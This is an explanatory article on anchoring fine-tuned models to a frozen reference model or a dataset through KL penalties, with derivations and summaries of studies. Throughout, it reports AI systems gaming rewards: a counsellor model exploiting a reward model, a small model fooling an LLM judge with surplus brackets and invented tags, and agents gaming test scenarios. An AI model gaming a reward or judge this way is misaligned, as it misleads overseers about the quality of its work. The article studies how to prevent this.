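# Anchoring fine-tuned models to human data or to their own pretrained version

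## What a fine-tuned model can be held to

Fine-tuning is further training that adapts a neural network to a particular purpose after it has learned from a large, general body of data. A known risk is that the network improves on the measures used in this training but gets worse in ways nobody measured. To guard against this, developers often add a term to the training objective that keeps the network close to something fixed, called an anchor. The anchor is usually a frozen copy of the network from before this round of training, but it can also be a dataset, often one that people wrote or recorded.

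### Pretraining, examples and rewards

Developers build large language models in stages. In pretraining, a network with random initial settings is trained on trillions of tokens (words or pieces of words) and learns to predict each one from those before it. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (Wang, Ramnath and colleagues, 2024) explains that the resulting model can continue text of the kind it has seen but has not been taught to follow a user's instructions.

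Supervised fine-tuning narrows that gap with worked examples. Developers pair prompts with good answers and train the model to assign those answers a higher probability. Researchers in robotics and game-playing call the same procedure behaviour cloning. Their examples are recorded actions, and the model learns to choose the action the demonstrator chose in each situation. A model trained this way on human demonstrations is an imitation policy.

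Reward-based fine-tuning replaces the worked examples with a score. The model writes its own answers, a scoring procedure rates them, and training makes the highly rated ones more probable. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the score comes from a reward model, a second network trained on pairs of answers to predict which one people prefer. For mathematics and code, a program can score answers by checking the final result or running tests. One widely used algorithm, GRPO, draws a group of answers to the same prompt, then makes those that score above the group's average more probable and those below it less probable.

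Researchers call the model being trained the policy, meaning that it assigns a probability to every possible output or action given an input. Supervised and reward-based training both shift these probabilities, and Wang and colleagues write the two updates as a single formula. In it, supervised fine-tuning gives every token in the dataset the same weight, while reward-based training takes tokens from the policy's own answers and weights them according to the reward.

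### Reward hacking and forgetting

A score is a stand-in for quality, and a policy can raise the score while the quality falls, which is called reward hacking. In 2016, OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* described how a badly specified reward can lead an agent to collect reward signals at the expense of every other measure of success.

Baldo, Farinhas and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Reward Hacking in Preference Reward Models with Evolving Penalties*, describe a clear recent case. They trained a 35-billion-parameter language model for 200 steps to act as a counsellor, using a reward model that had learned the preferences of clinical psychologists. The reward kept rising, but the model's score on MindEval, an outside benchmark of mental-health conversations, peaked at 3.69 and then fell to 3.37. A second run, on short stories, showed the same pattern, with the score on a creative-writing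 benchmark falling from a peak of 58.9 to 54.8. Benchmarks only estimate quality, but the outputs leave little doubt that it fell. By the end, about 60% of the counsellor's replies opened with "Okay", and almost every story contained the word "galactic", regardless of the prompt.

A single reply that opens with "Okay" is harmless, as Baldo and colleagues point out. The problem is how often replies open that way across the distribution, which a reward model can't measure by scoring one answer at a time. Reward models can also mislead because, as Ye, Zheng and colleagues (2025) argue in *Data-regularized Reinforcement Learning for Diffusion Models at Scale*, those for images and video track human preference only near the data they were trained on. A policy that moves away from that data can earn high scores that are meaningless.

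The term now also covers finished agents that game a task instead of solving it. InternetUA's *Агенти OpenAI та Anthropic AI займаються шахрайствами набагато менше, ніж конкуренти* (2026) reports a test by the security company Gray Swan in which the rate of gaming across 25 scenarios ranged from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google DeepMind's Gemini 3.8 Flash.

Forgetting is the loss of earlier abilities during fine-tuning, and it can happen even when the reward has no flaws. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) fine-tuned a 3-billion-parameter language model on mathematics questions and tested it on unrelated benchmarks. Supervised fine-tuning sharply lowered scores on those benchmarks even when it brought only small gains in mathematics, while reinforcement learning hardly changed them, even without an explicit anchor.

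*Forgetting in Language Models* (Marek, Cho and colleagues, 2026) shows a starker case of forgetting in a very small model that learned addition, digit reversal, sorting and modular addition one after another. Under ordinary training, accuracy on the earlier tasks collapsed as the model learned each new one. The paper defines forgetting as a change in the model's outputs on earlier data, which suggests a remedy of keeping those outputs fixed.

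### Measuring distance from an anchor

To hold a policy near an anchor, a developer needs a number for how far apart two distributions are. The usual choice is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, or KL divergence. For distributions P and Q over the same outputs x,

KL(P || Q) = Σ P(x) · ln( P(x) / Q(x) ).

The KL divergence of P from Q is the average, over outputs drawn from P, of the logarithm of each output's probability under P divided by its probability under Q. It is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. Practitioners often call it "KL distance", though Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, notes that it does not meet the formal requirements of a distance. For example, swapping P and Q can change the result.

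Reverse KL is KL(policy || anchor), an average over the policy's own samples. Forward KL is KL(anchor || policy), an average over the anchor's samples. Suppose a model writes only two kinds of story, one set on Earth and one set in space. The anchor writes each kind half the time. After reward training, the policy writes space stories 99% of the time. Then

reverse KL = 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.50) + 0.01 · ln(0.01/0.50) = 0.676 − 0.039 = 0.637

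forward KL = 0.50 · ln(0.50/0.99) + 0.50 · ln(0.50/0.01) = −0.342 + 1.956 = 1.614.

If the share of Earth stories falls further, to one in ten thousand, reverse KL rises slightly to 0.692. It can never exceed 0.693 (the logarithm of 2), even if the policy stops writing Earth stories altogether. Forward KL rises to 3.912 and has no upper limit, because half of the anchor's samples are Earth stories and each one counts heavily against a policy that almost never writes them.

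Swapping the anchor and the policy also swaps the two KL values. If the anchor writes Earth stories 99% of the time and the policy writes each kind half the time, reverse KL is 1.614 and forward KL is 0.637. If the anchor never writes space stories, reverse KL is infinite, because half of the policy's output has zero probability under the anchor. Forward KL rises only to 0.693, because it averages over the anchor's samples, which include no space stories.

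*TMPO* (2026) states the general rule that forward KL is infinite if the policy gives zero probability to any output the anchor can produce, while reverse KL adds no penalty for outputs the policy never produces. A distribution's support is the set of outputs to which it gives non-zero probability. The policy's support lies within the anchor's if reverse KL is finite, and contains the anchor's if forward KL is finite. The literature calls reverse KL "mode-seeking", because the policy may settle on one kind of good output, and forward KL "mode-covering".

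Which behaviour is better depends on the task. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026) compares both directions on a 1.7-billion-parameter model learning mathematics and finds that reverse KL works better, probably because forward KL keeps the outputs more varied than mathematics needs. That variety might be essential for a model that writes stories.

### The reference penalty and the data term

Developers usually anchor a model during reward training with a reference penalty. Before training starts, they freeze a copy of the model, most often the version that has already been through supervised fine-tuning, to serve as the reference model. The policy, which is the model being trained, then writes an answer, and both models compute how probable that answer is. The more probable the answer is under the policy than under the reference model, the larger the penalty subtracted from the reward. Averaged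 over many answers, the penalty is the reverse KL multiplied by a coefficient that the developers set. An answer that the reference model would almost never give therefore needs a high reward to outweigh its penalty.

Developers introduced this penalty to stabilise training and prevent reward hacking, and Shenfeld and colleagues note that it also reduces forgetting. It is no longer universal. In *Lecture 10*, Lambert lists several 2026 recipes for training tool-using agents that leave it out, including those for GLM-5 and Kimi K3.

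With a data term, training rewards the policy for assigning high likelihood to examples in a fixed dataset picked by the developer, while also rewarding it for scoring well. The data term is computed on those examples, not on the policy's own answers. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an early instruction-following model, used pretraining text as the dataset.

Raising likelihood on a dataset is the same as lowering forward KL from that dataset. The logarithm of a ratio is a difference of logarithms, so forward KL splits into two averages over the data. One depends only on how varied the data are, so training cannot change it. The other is the negative log-likelihood of the data under the policy, which supervised fine-tuning already minimises.

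Many image and video generators are diffusion models, for which training on the exact likelihood of an output takes a lot of computation. During training, a fixed procedure adds random noise to a real image in many small steps until little but noise remains, and the network learns to predict the noise at each step. The training loss is the squared error of these predictions. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise and removes a little of the predicted noise at a time. Song, Murray and colleagues (2021), in *Maximum Likelihood Training of Score-Based Diffusion Models*, proved that with one weighting of the noise levels the training loss is, up to a constant, an upper bound on the negative log-likelihood of the data, so lowering the loss raises a lower bound on the log-likelihood. The losses in everyday use weight the noise levels differently, though *GUDA* (2026) describes the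 common ones as weighted forms of the same kind of bound. A data term for a diffusion model is therefore the ordinary diffusion loss on the chosen dataset, which is how Ye and colleagues use it. In control, *Diffusion Policies as an Expressive Policy Class for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2022) combines a behaviour-cloning term of this kind with a term that favours high-value actions.

### Three separate choices

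"KL to the old model" and "training on human data", often treated as the two options for anchoring, each combine a choice of anchor, of whose samples to measure on, and of KL direction. The table gives the usual combinations. In it, piKL is a method that kept a program for the board game Diplomacy close to a model of human players. Replay means mixing examples of earlier training data, or imitations of them, into later training; in self-generated replay, the frozen model writes the imitations.

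| Anchor | Whose samples | KL direction | A familiar method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | The policy's | Reverse | RLHF with a KL penalty |
| Human dataset | The dataset's | Forward | InstructGPT's pretraining mix |
| Model fitted to human data | The policy's | Reverse | piKL |
| Samples from the reference model | The reference model's | Forward | Self-generated replay |

What a model retains after fine-tuning depends on the anchor as well as the direction of the KL divergence. Minimising forward KL trains a model to cover whatever its anchor contains. Shenfeld and colleagues found that supervised fine-tuning, which minimises forward KL, did not protect old abilities, and the choice of anchor explains much of this result. Their anchor was a set of new mathematics answers, and a model can cover those answers perfectly while losing everything the set leaves out. When Marek and colleagues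 added forward KL from the old model's own samples, their small arithmetic model could still do all of its earlier tasks.

When KL compares two models' whole outputs, its direction determines whose samples to average over. But a developer can also compare the models' next-token predictions at every position in any text, including text that neither model wrote, so the text and the direction are then separate choices.

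Marek and colleagues did this while teaching a small Llama model to write Verilog, a language for describing computer chips. Llama's pretraining data are not public, so they borrowed text from the corpus of another model, OLMo 3. One version anchored the policy to the original Llama by penalizing changes in its next-token predictions on the borrowed text, and forgetting almost vanished. Another version anchored the policy to the text itself by training it to assign high likelihood to the same text, and it forgot more than it did with no replay at all. The text came from a distribution unfamiliar to Llama, which they offer as a possible explanation.

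Papers often describe the datasets used for supervised fine-tuning and for data terms as "curated", which means that somebody selected the examples but not always that a person made them. Models now write many post-training datasets. In rejection-sampling fine-tuning, one of the methods that Wang and colleagues survey, a model answers each question several times, a check removes the wrong answers, and the remaining ones become the training set. Ye and colleagues allow the dataset for their data term to be "either real or synthetic", and they have the reference model generate a substitute when the original training data are unavailable.

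## The penalty toward a reference model

A few lines of algebra give the exact policy that training with the reference penalty would produce if it succeeded completely. That policy shows what the penalty protects and how a model can lose most of its variety, or exploit a flawed reward, even when the penalty works as designed.

### The objective and its optimum

For a given prompt, training looks for the policy with the highest value of

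J = E[ r(y) ] − β · KL(policy || ref).

Here y is an answer drawn from the policy, E is the average over such answers, r(y) is the reward, ref is the reference model and β is the coefficient that sets the strength of the penalty. Reverse KL is an average over the same answers, so the two terms combine into one:

J = E[ r(y) − β · ln( policy(y) / ref(y) ) ].

Now define a target distribution that multiplies each of the reference model's probabilities by an exponential of the reward:

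target(y) = ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) / Z.

Z is the sum of ref(y) · exp( r(y) / β ) over all possible answers, and dividing by it makes the probabilities add up to one. Solving this definition for r(y) and substituting the result into J leaves

J = β · ln Z − β · KL(policy || target).

The policy has no effect on Z, and a KL divergence is never negative, so J is highest when the policy equals the target. Statisticians call this kind of target an exponential tilt of the reference model. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, conclude that reward training with this penalty amounts to matching a distribution, because raising J means lowering the reverse KL between the policy and the target. A forward KL penalty has a different optimum.

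### One training step

Nobody can compute the target directly for a language model, since Z is a sum over every possible answer. Training approaches it in small steps instead. In each step, the policy writes answers, a reward model or a checking program scores them, and the frozen reference model gives its own probability for every token. The penalty at each token is

β · ( ln policy(token) − ln ref(token) ),

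where both probabilities take the prompt and the earlier tokens as given. The reward usually arrives in one lump at the end of the answer, while the penalty is spread across the tokens, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes. The update then favours answers whose reward, net of the penalty, beats the average for that prompt.

If the policy gives a token a probability of 0.5 and the reference model gives it 0.1, the log-ratio is 1.61, so with β at 0.05 the penalty is 0.08. A token gets a small bonus instead when the reference model gives it a higher probability than the policy does.

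The log-ratios estimate the reverse KL. Developers can subtract that estimate from the reward, or add it to the training loss and let the software differentiate it. Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) show in *A Comedy of Estimators* that the plain log-ratio gives the correct gradient, on average, when it is in the reward. Its average gradient is zero when it is in the loss, so it adds noise without pulling the model toward the reference model. When they trained a 7-billion-parameter model on mathematics with the log-ratio in the loss, some runs became unstable.

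GRPO usually puts a different estimate in the loss: ref/policy − 1 − ln( ref/policy ), computed at each token. Zhang and Ba (2026) note in *EMA Policy Gradient* that the average value of this estimate is the reverse KL at that token, but its gradient is that of forward KL. A training run described as using reverse KL may therefore follow the gradient of forward KL, computed on text that the policy wrote.

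Shah and colleagues found that the correct gradient produced better models, both on mathematics and on science questions outside the training task. Zhang and Ba nevertheless recommend a token-by-token penalty in the loss for reasoning models. A penalty in the reward counts the divergence of every later token against each token, and reasoning models write very long answers. Shah and colleagues capped answers at 1,024 tokens in their main experiments, so answer length may explain part of the disagreement.

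### What the optimum preserves

Dividing the target's probability for one answer by its probability for another cancels Z and leaves

ln( target(y₁) / target(y₂) ) = ln( ref(y₁) / ref(y₂) ) + ( r(y₁) − r(y₂) ) / β.

If two answers receive the same reward, the last term is zero and their relative odds are the same as in the reference model. Suppose a reference model gets a math question wrong 70% of the time, solves it by a common method 27% of the time and by a rare method 3% of the time. A correct answer has a reward of 1 and a wrong answer has a reward of 0.

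| | Wrong answer | Common method | Rare method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 70% | 27% | 3% |
| Optimum at β = 0.5 | 24% | 68.4% | 7.6% |
| Optimum at β = 0.1 | 0.01% | 90% | 10% |

Training removes the errors, and the common method remains nine times as likely as the rare one at any value of β. A reward that measures only correctness doesn't depend on tone, grammar or choice of language, so at the optimum the policy keeps the reference model's habits in all of them. This is the penalty's main benefit, but the policy keeps the reference model's biases for the same reason. If the rare method is better but the reward scores both methods the same, no value of β will make it more common relative to the other.

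A reward gap between two answers multiplies their relative probability by e raised to the gap divided by β. GX-Chen and colleagues consider two answers that are equally probable under the reference model but differ in reward by 0.1. With β at 0.001, a common setting, the higher-scoring answer becomes e¹⁰⁰, or more than 10⁴³, times as likely as the other. Reward models' scores are rarely accurate to within 0.1, so at this setting their errors can determine almost everything the policy writes.

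A rarer answer becomes more likely than a more common one when its extra reward exceeds β times the difference in their log-probabilities under the reference model. In one simulation, the two best outputs had rewards of 0.75 and 1.0 and log-probabilities of about −4.05 and −5.95, respectively. The switch should therefore occur at β = 0.25/1.90, or about 0.132, and the trained policy's preference did change between β = 0.15 and β = 0.10.

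Under the penalty, an output that the reference model can never produce has zero probability however high its reward, and every other output keeps a positive probability. From the fact that these probabilities stay positive, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that the penalty prevents collapse onto a few outputs. The probabilities do stay positive, but they can be as small as 10⁻⁴³, so the model can still produce only a few outputs in practice.

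### Why variety disappears

Reward training often makes a model's outputs more alike, and a common explanation is that reverse KL is mode-seeking. GX-Chen and colleagues argue that reverse KL's reputation for this comes from fitting simple distributions, such as a single bell curve, to complicated ones. A large neural network is flexible enough to match a target with several peaks under either direction of KL. When the trained policy has only one peak, it is usually because the target has only one. This happens when β is small and rewards vary, or when correct answers earn equal rewards and the reference model strongly favours one of them.

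They tested this by training a 3-billion-parameter model to output either 1 or 2. Either number earned a reward of 1 if it was in the right format. Across a range of β values and random seeds, all but one of the ordinary runs ended up producing a single number. Most produced 1, which the model had favoured before training.

The formula doesn't fully account for this result. With equal rewards, the optimum keeps the old odds between 1 and 2, so a run that stops producing one of them has gone past the optimum. The training process itself seems to add to the loss of variety. Wang, Shen and colleagues studied a very small model that learned to find paths through a network of 100 points in *Benefits and Pitfalls of Reinforcement Learning for Language Model Planning* (2025). Without a KL penalty, the variety of its paths kept shrinking even after it reached 100% accuracy in training. The penalty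 preserved variety but reduced accuracy somewhat.

*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) goes further and traces the collapse to the practice of maximising average reward, which the KL penalty merely opposes. The remedy it proposes is to divide each outcome's reward by the probability that the policy gives to that outcome. GX-Chen and colleagues also change the reward and leave the penalty in place. Their method, Mode Anchored Reward Augmentation (MARA), sets a threshold for a good answer and finds z, the good answer in the batch that is most probable under the reference model. Every good answer y then receives the reward

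r(z) + β · ( ln ref(z) − ln ref(y) ).

Using this reward in the exponential tilt gives every good answer the same probability. In the mathematics example with β at 0.1, the rare method would get a bonus of 0.22, and each of the two methods would appear in about half of the answers.

With this change, many of the runs on the number task produced 1 and 2 about equally often. On open-ended chat prompts, a 1.7-billion-parameter model scored 1.45 on a reward model not used in its training, compared with 1.32 for GRPO, and gave an average of 4.14 distinct kinds of answer, compared with 3.96. Both margins are about one standard error or less. In a drug-design task, the method raised the number of distinct high-scoring molecules from 6,569 to 6,834.

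MARA's bonus cancels the reference model's influence among all answers above the threshold, so training no longer favors the more familiar ones. This is harmless when a program has confirmed that the answers are correct, but risky when a learned reward model sets the threshold, because its scores are least reliable on unusual answers.

### Over-optimisation

The discussion so far has treated the reward as accurate, but in practice it is a proxy. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured what happens as a policy moves away from its starting point while optimizing a proxy reward. Human judgements were too expensive to collect at the scale they needed, so they used a large "gold" reward model in place of people. They had it label pairs of answers and trained smaller proxy reward models on those labels. They then trained policies on the proxies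 and tracked the policies' gold scores.

The gold score rose, peaked and fell while the proxy score kept climbing. With d as the square root of the reverse KL from the initial policy, the gold score under reinforcement learning fitted

gold score = d · ( a − b · ln d ),

where a and b are constants that depend on the reward model. This curve peaks at d = exp( a/b − 1 ). If the formula still holds further out, the whole gain is gone once KL reaches about 7.4 times its value at the peak. Larger proxies and more training data gave better gold scores. Proxies trained on fewer than about 2,000 comparisons were little better than chance.

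Gao and colleagues attribute most of the fall to policies producing outputs unlike those the proxy was trained on. If longer answers were always better in the proxy's training data, for example, it would keep rewarding length well after extra length stopped helping. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) finds that the same curve fits methods that train on preference pairs without a separate reward model.

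They found that adding the reference penalty did not raise the gold score that a policy reached at a given KL. It only made training settle earlier on the same curve, much as stopping the run sooner would. They warn that this finding may be sensitive to the training settings, but it suggests that the penalty limits how far a policy moves from the reference model without improving its answers at a given distance.

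How far is too far depends on how much the reward model knows. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove in a simplified model that the achievable gain grows roughly as

√( min( ln M, K ) ),

where M is the number of human comparisons behind the reward model and K is the permitted KL. The reasoning resembles picking the best of many random draws. The best of N draws from a bell curve improves only as the square root of ln N, and picking it costs about ln N in KL. M comparisons can provide information about at most 2M answers, so they support a search of only about that size. Any KL beyond ln M buys nothing and risks over-optimisation.

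In practice, extra data allows very little extra movement away from the reference model. Going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 roughly doubles ln M, which doubles the optimal KL and raises the achievable gain by about 40%. Aouad and colleagues tested the relationship over that range with a 70-billion-parameter gold model. For their smallest proxy, the square root of ln M explained 99.2% of the variation in peak gold score, but ln M itself explained 99.0%. The difference in fit was clearer for the larger proxies. They optimised by selecting or reweighting finished answers and have not yet tested the relationship on policies trained by reinforcement learning.

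### Measuring divergence on the states a policy visits

KL may also be the wrong measure of distance. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) note that designers choose a proxy because it tracks their real goal under ordinary behaviour. In a traffic simulation, average speed is a reasonable proxy for short journey times as long as cars drive the way people do. A policy trained to maximise average speed made its cars block the motorway on-ramps, so traffic on the motorway flowed freely but the cars behind them never got on.

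One proposed change to the penalty is to compare the states a policy reaches, as well as the actions it takes in each state. In a simulation of insulin dosing, a policy that gave slightly less insulin than the original at each step stayed close to it in its actions, but the patient's glucose drifted far outside the healthy range.

The other change replaces KL with the chi-squared divergence. KL averages the logarithm of the probability ratio between the new policy and the old one, while chi-squared averages the ratio minus one. A situation that is 100 times as likely under the new policy contributes 4.6 to the average in KL and 99 in chi-squared. At 10,000 times, the figures are 9.2 and 9,999. Chi-squared therefore makes it much harder for a high reward to offset the penalty for a few bizarre outputs.

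With both changes, Laidlaw and colleagues can prove a guarantee. Let c be the correlation between the proxy and the true reward over the states and actions of the original policy, and measure each gain in standard deviations under that policy. Then

true gain ≥ (1/c) · ( proxy gain − √( (1 − c²) · χ² ) ).

If c is 0.8 and the chi-squared divergence is 1, any proxy gain above 0.6 standard deviations guarantees a real improvement. The paper also shows that almost no penalty on actions alone can provide such a guarantee.

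The experiments covered four simulated environments and a language model. The table gives the median true reward for each penalty at its best coefficient. Higher values are better.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Gridworld | Language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 5.86 | 16.37 |
| No penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 2.35 | 9.16 |
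| KL on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 6.33 | 16.81 |
| Chi-squared on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 6.24 | 16.94 |
| KL on states and actions | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | 6.86 | – |
| Chi-squared on states and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 9.17 | – |

Any penalty was far better than none. In the glucose simulation, nearly all of the further improvement came from basing the penalty on visited states, and replacing KL with chi-squared added little. Chi-squared made a large difference only in the gridworld, a small puzzle about watering tomatoes. In the pandemic simulation, the best result (−10.24) came from a KL penalty on states alone.

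For a language model that writes a single reply, the prompt is the only state and the reply is the only action, so measuring visited states changes nothing. The only remaining difference is the choice of divergence, and the gap of 0.13 is smaller than the variation between KL runs. The case for measuring visited states is stronger for agents that use tools over many turns, since each action affects what they encounter next. However, developers can't compute the divergence between visited states directly, so Laidlaw and colleagues had to train a second network to estimate it.

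### Adjusting the coefficient and moving the reference

The KL that a policy ends up with depends on the scale of the rewards and the length of training as well as on β. Some developers therefore use an adaptive coefficient. They choose a target KL, then raise β when the measured KL is above the target and lower it when the measured KL is below. The reference model stays the same throughout.

*Scaling Up RL* (2025) reports that in long runs the KL term can come to dominate the loss, until the policy barely changes. Its solution is to periodically replace the reference model with a recent copy of the policy.

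If the first round of training reaches its optimum, the new reference model is proportional to ref(y) · exp( r(y)/β ). Each further round multiplies by the same exponential, so after i rounds the policy is proportional to ref(y) · exp( i · r(y)/β ). Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) note in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that this equals a single round with the original reference model and a coefficient of β/i. In the mathematics example, five rounds at β = 0.5 give the results in the row for β = 0.1. Each reset therefore weakens the limit on total drift, although in theory answers with equal rewards still keep their original odds.

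Resets can still work better than a weaker penalty. In Ackermann and colleagues' experiments on summarising Reddit posts, resets raised a 1-billion-parameter model's win rate against reference summaries from 62.2% to 78.1%, and no fixed β they tried did as well. They argue that long training between resets brings the policy to flat regions of the reward, where a small change in the answers barely changes the score and the reward model is more accurate. But resets made no real difference for one of the four models on that task, and on general instructions a 3-billion-parameter model did worse with them (49.2%) than with a fixed reference model (52.8%).

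Zhang and Ba move the reference model a little at every step, by making its weights a running average of the policy's:

new average = η · old average + (1 − η) · policy weights,

with η just below 1. Under a fixed reference model, the pull back toward it grows with distance until it cancels the push from the reward, and the policy stops. Their analysis implies that a running average behaves differently. If the push stays constant, the gap between the policy and the average settles at a constant size, and the two keep moving together. The penalty then limits the speed of change and sets no limit on how far the policy eventually goes.

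This change and a more precise estimate of KL together raised a 1.5-billion-parameter model's score on Olympiad mathematics from 50.8% to 53.9%. For a 3-billion-parameter model that answers questions with a search engine, accuracy on one benchmark rose from 29.7% to 45.8%. These comparisons don't separate the effects of the two changes.

At the extreme, the reference can be the policy that generated the latest batch of answers. *Target Policy Optimization* (2026) uses this reference for models trained from scratch, which have no earlier abilities to protect. Removing the penalty made GRPO collapse when rewards were sparse, so the penalty can keep training stable even when it doesn't hold the policy close to the original model.

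### Leaving the penalty out

Many developers drop the penalty when a program can check the answers. *DAPO* (2025), which describes a widely copied training recipe, argues that the penalty is unnecessary because a model learning to reason at length has to move far from where it started. The recipe also replaces the reward model with a check of the final answer, so there are no learned scores for the model to exploit. *Compass-Thinker-7B Technical Report* (2025) adds that removing the penalty lets the model reach more of its potential without making training unstable.

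Ackermann and colleagues tested the penalty directly on school mathematics problems. When a program checked the answers, a 0.5-billion-parameter model reached 52.1% accuracy without the penalty and 44.2% with it. For a 1.5-billion-parameter model, accuracy was almost the same either way. They then replaced the program with a small language model that judged each answer. The larger model's true accuracy was 37.5% before training. It fell to 1.9% without the penalty and rose to 55.5% with it. The smaller model learned to fool the judge with surplus brackets and invented formatting tags.

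Training on a checkable reward can still go wrong. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2025) cites earlier work in which models hacked rewards for obeying checkable constraints when the KL penalty was weak. Ackermann and colleagues saw a milder problem on competition mathematics without a penalty. After the first 250 steps, accuracy fell on the hardest questions but held up on the easiest. Their remedy drops the reference model and penalises steep gradients in the reward objective. It beat the KL penalty with both kinds of reward, reaching 67.8% with the language-model judge.

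The penalty can also matter for reasons unrelated to the optimum. *Improved Visual-Spatial Reasoning via R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025) reports that training a model to reason about space in video easily collapsed without a penalty, and that a β of 0.0001 prevented this. At that setting, a reward gap of 1 multiplies the odds between two answers by e¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, so the reference model has almost no effect on which is more likely at the optimum. The penalty must therefore have helped during training, by keeping the policy stable enough to go on learning.

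## The penalty toward a dataset

A developer can anchor a policy to a dataset by adding the log-likelihood of the dataset's examples to the reward objective. The best policy under this objective keeps some probability on every example, but it can put most of its probability on an output that is not in the dataset.

### Likelihood and forward KL

Let p_D(y) be the share of a dataset's examples, for a given prompt, that consist of the output y. In symbols, the earlier split of forward KL into two averages over the data is

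KL(p_D || policy) = E_D[ ln p_D(y) ] − E_D[ ln policy(y) ].

Only the second average depends on the policy. Lambert points out that the supervised fine-tuning loss and forward KL therefore have the same gradients and reach their minimum at the same policy.

With a data term, training looks for the policy with the highest value of

J = E[ r(y) ] + γ · E_D[ ln policy(y) ],

where γ sets the strength of the anchor. Alongside each ordinary reward update, the developer draws a batch of examples from the dataset and raises their likelihood.

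In *Forward KL Regularized Preference Optimization for Aligning Diffusion Policies*, Shan, Fan and colleagues (2024) use the identity to remove a reference model from their objective. They train policies for simulated robots and start with a forward KL penalty toward a frozen model of recorded behaviour. Because that model closely matches the recordings, they average over the recordings instead of samples from the model, which leaves a likelihood term on the dataset.

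Averaging over data also makes it easier to restore kinds of text that a policy has almost stopped producing. Zhang and Ba traced GRPO's usual KL estimate to the gradient of forward KL, but the estimate uses only the policy's own text. Suppose half the stories in a dataset are set on Earth, as in the earlier example, but the policy writes one only once in 10,000 attempts. A batch of a few hundred of its answers will probably contain no Earth stories, so nothing in it will directly raise their probability. A batch drawn from the dataset will be about half Earth stories.

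### The optimum under a data term

At the best policy, moving a little probability from one output to another cannot raise J. Adding probability to an output y raises J at the rate

r(y) + γ · p_D(y) / policy(y).

This rate must therefore have the same value, L, for every output with positive probability. Solving for the policy gives

policy(y) = γ · p_D(y) / ( L − r(y) ).

GX-Chen and colleagues derive this formula for forward KL toward a reference model, and the same algebra applies to a dataset. L is at least the highest reward any output can earn, since otherwise shifting probability to that output would raise J. If a value in that range makes the probabilities add up to one, L equals that value.

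For an output missing from the data, p_D is zero and the rate is the reward. If that reward is below L, the output gets no probability. Suppose the best missing output has a higher reward than every output in the dataset. If L equals that reward and the probabilities of the dataset's outputs add up to less than one, the missing output gets the remainder. If several missing outputs tie for the highest reward, J is the same however the remainder is divided among them.

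The formula also limits how far training can reduce the probability of any output in the dataset. With rewards between 0 and 1, L cannot exceed 1 + γ, so every output keeps at least γ/(1 + γ) of its share of the data, or one eleventh at γ = 0.1. The reference penalty instead tilts the reference model exponentially, which at β = 0.1 can reduce an output's probability by a factor of up to about 22,000.

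AlphaZero, a program that learned to play board games at a superhuman level, was using something close to this formula before anyone had derived it. It chooses moves by exploring possible continuations, guided by a neural network's initial probability for each move. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo Tree Search as Regularized Policy Optimization*, show that the share of the search spent on each move approximates

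λ · prior(move) / ( α − value(move) ).

The prior is the network's initial probability, the value is the search's estimate of how good the move is, and α corresponds to L. The coefficient λ shrinks as the search gets longer, so the estimated values gradually outweigh the prior. The program did better with the exact formula than with the approximation, especially when it had time for only a short search.

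A developer who trains with a data term but prefers the exponential tilt can recover it by transforming the rewards first, as Ye and colleagues do for image and video generators.

### One example under both anchors

Suppose a policy has three possible outputs. A is ordinary, makes up 90% of the data and earns a reward of 0. B is good, makes up 10% of the data and earns 0.5. C is a hack that exploits a flaw in the reward. It never appears in the data, but it earns 1. The reference model gives C a probability of 0.0001 and otherwise matches the data.

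With the data term at γ = 0.1, L equals C's reward of 1. A's share is 0.1 × 0.9 / 1 = 0.09, B's is 0.1 × 0.1 / 0.5 = 0.02, and C's is the remaining 0.89. As γ rises, C's share falls linearly and reaches zero at γ ≈ 0.91.

| Anchor and strength | A (ordinary) | B (good) | C (hack) | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Data term, γ = 0.1 | 9% | 2% | 89% | 0.90 |
| Data term, γ = 0.46 | 42% | 9% | 49% | 0.54 |
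| Data term, γ = 1 | 83% | 17% | 0% | 0.09 |
| Reference penalty, β = 0.05 | 0.002% | 4% | 96% | 0.98 |
| Reference penalty, β = 0.1 | 5% | 83% | 12% | 0.54 |
| Reference penalty, β = 1 | 84% | 15% | 0.03% | 0.08 |

The two coefficients are on different scales, so comparing the rows for γ = 0.1 and β = 0.1 is weak evidence about which anchor is better. In the formula for the optimum, β appears inside an exponential, while γ is a simple multiplier. Halving β from 0.1 to 0.05 raises the hack's share from 12% to 96%.

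A fairer comparison uses settings that earn the same average reward. At an average reward of 0.54, the policy with the reference penalty mostly writes the good output and uses the hack 12% of the time. The policy with the data term uses the hack 49% of the time, but it still writes the ordinary output 42% of the time, compared with 5% under the reference penalty. The data term keeps the policy from dropping outputs that people write, while a strong reference penalty limits the hack, which people never write. A weak reference penalty does neither here.

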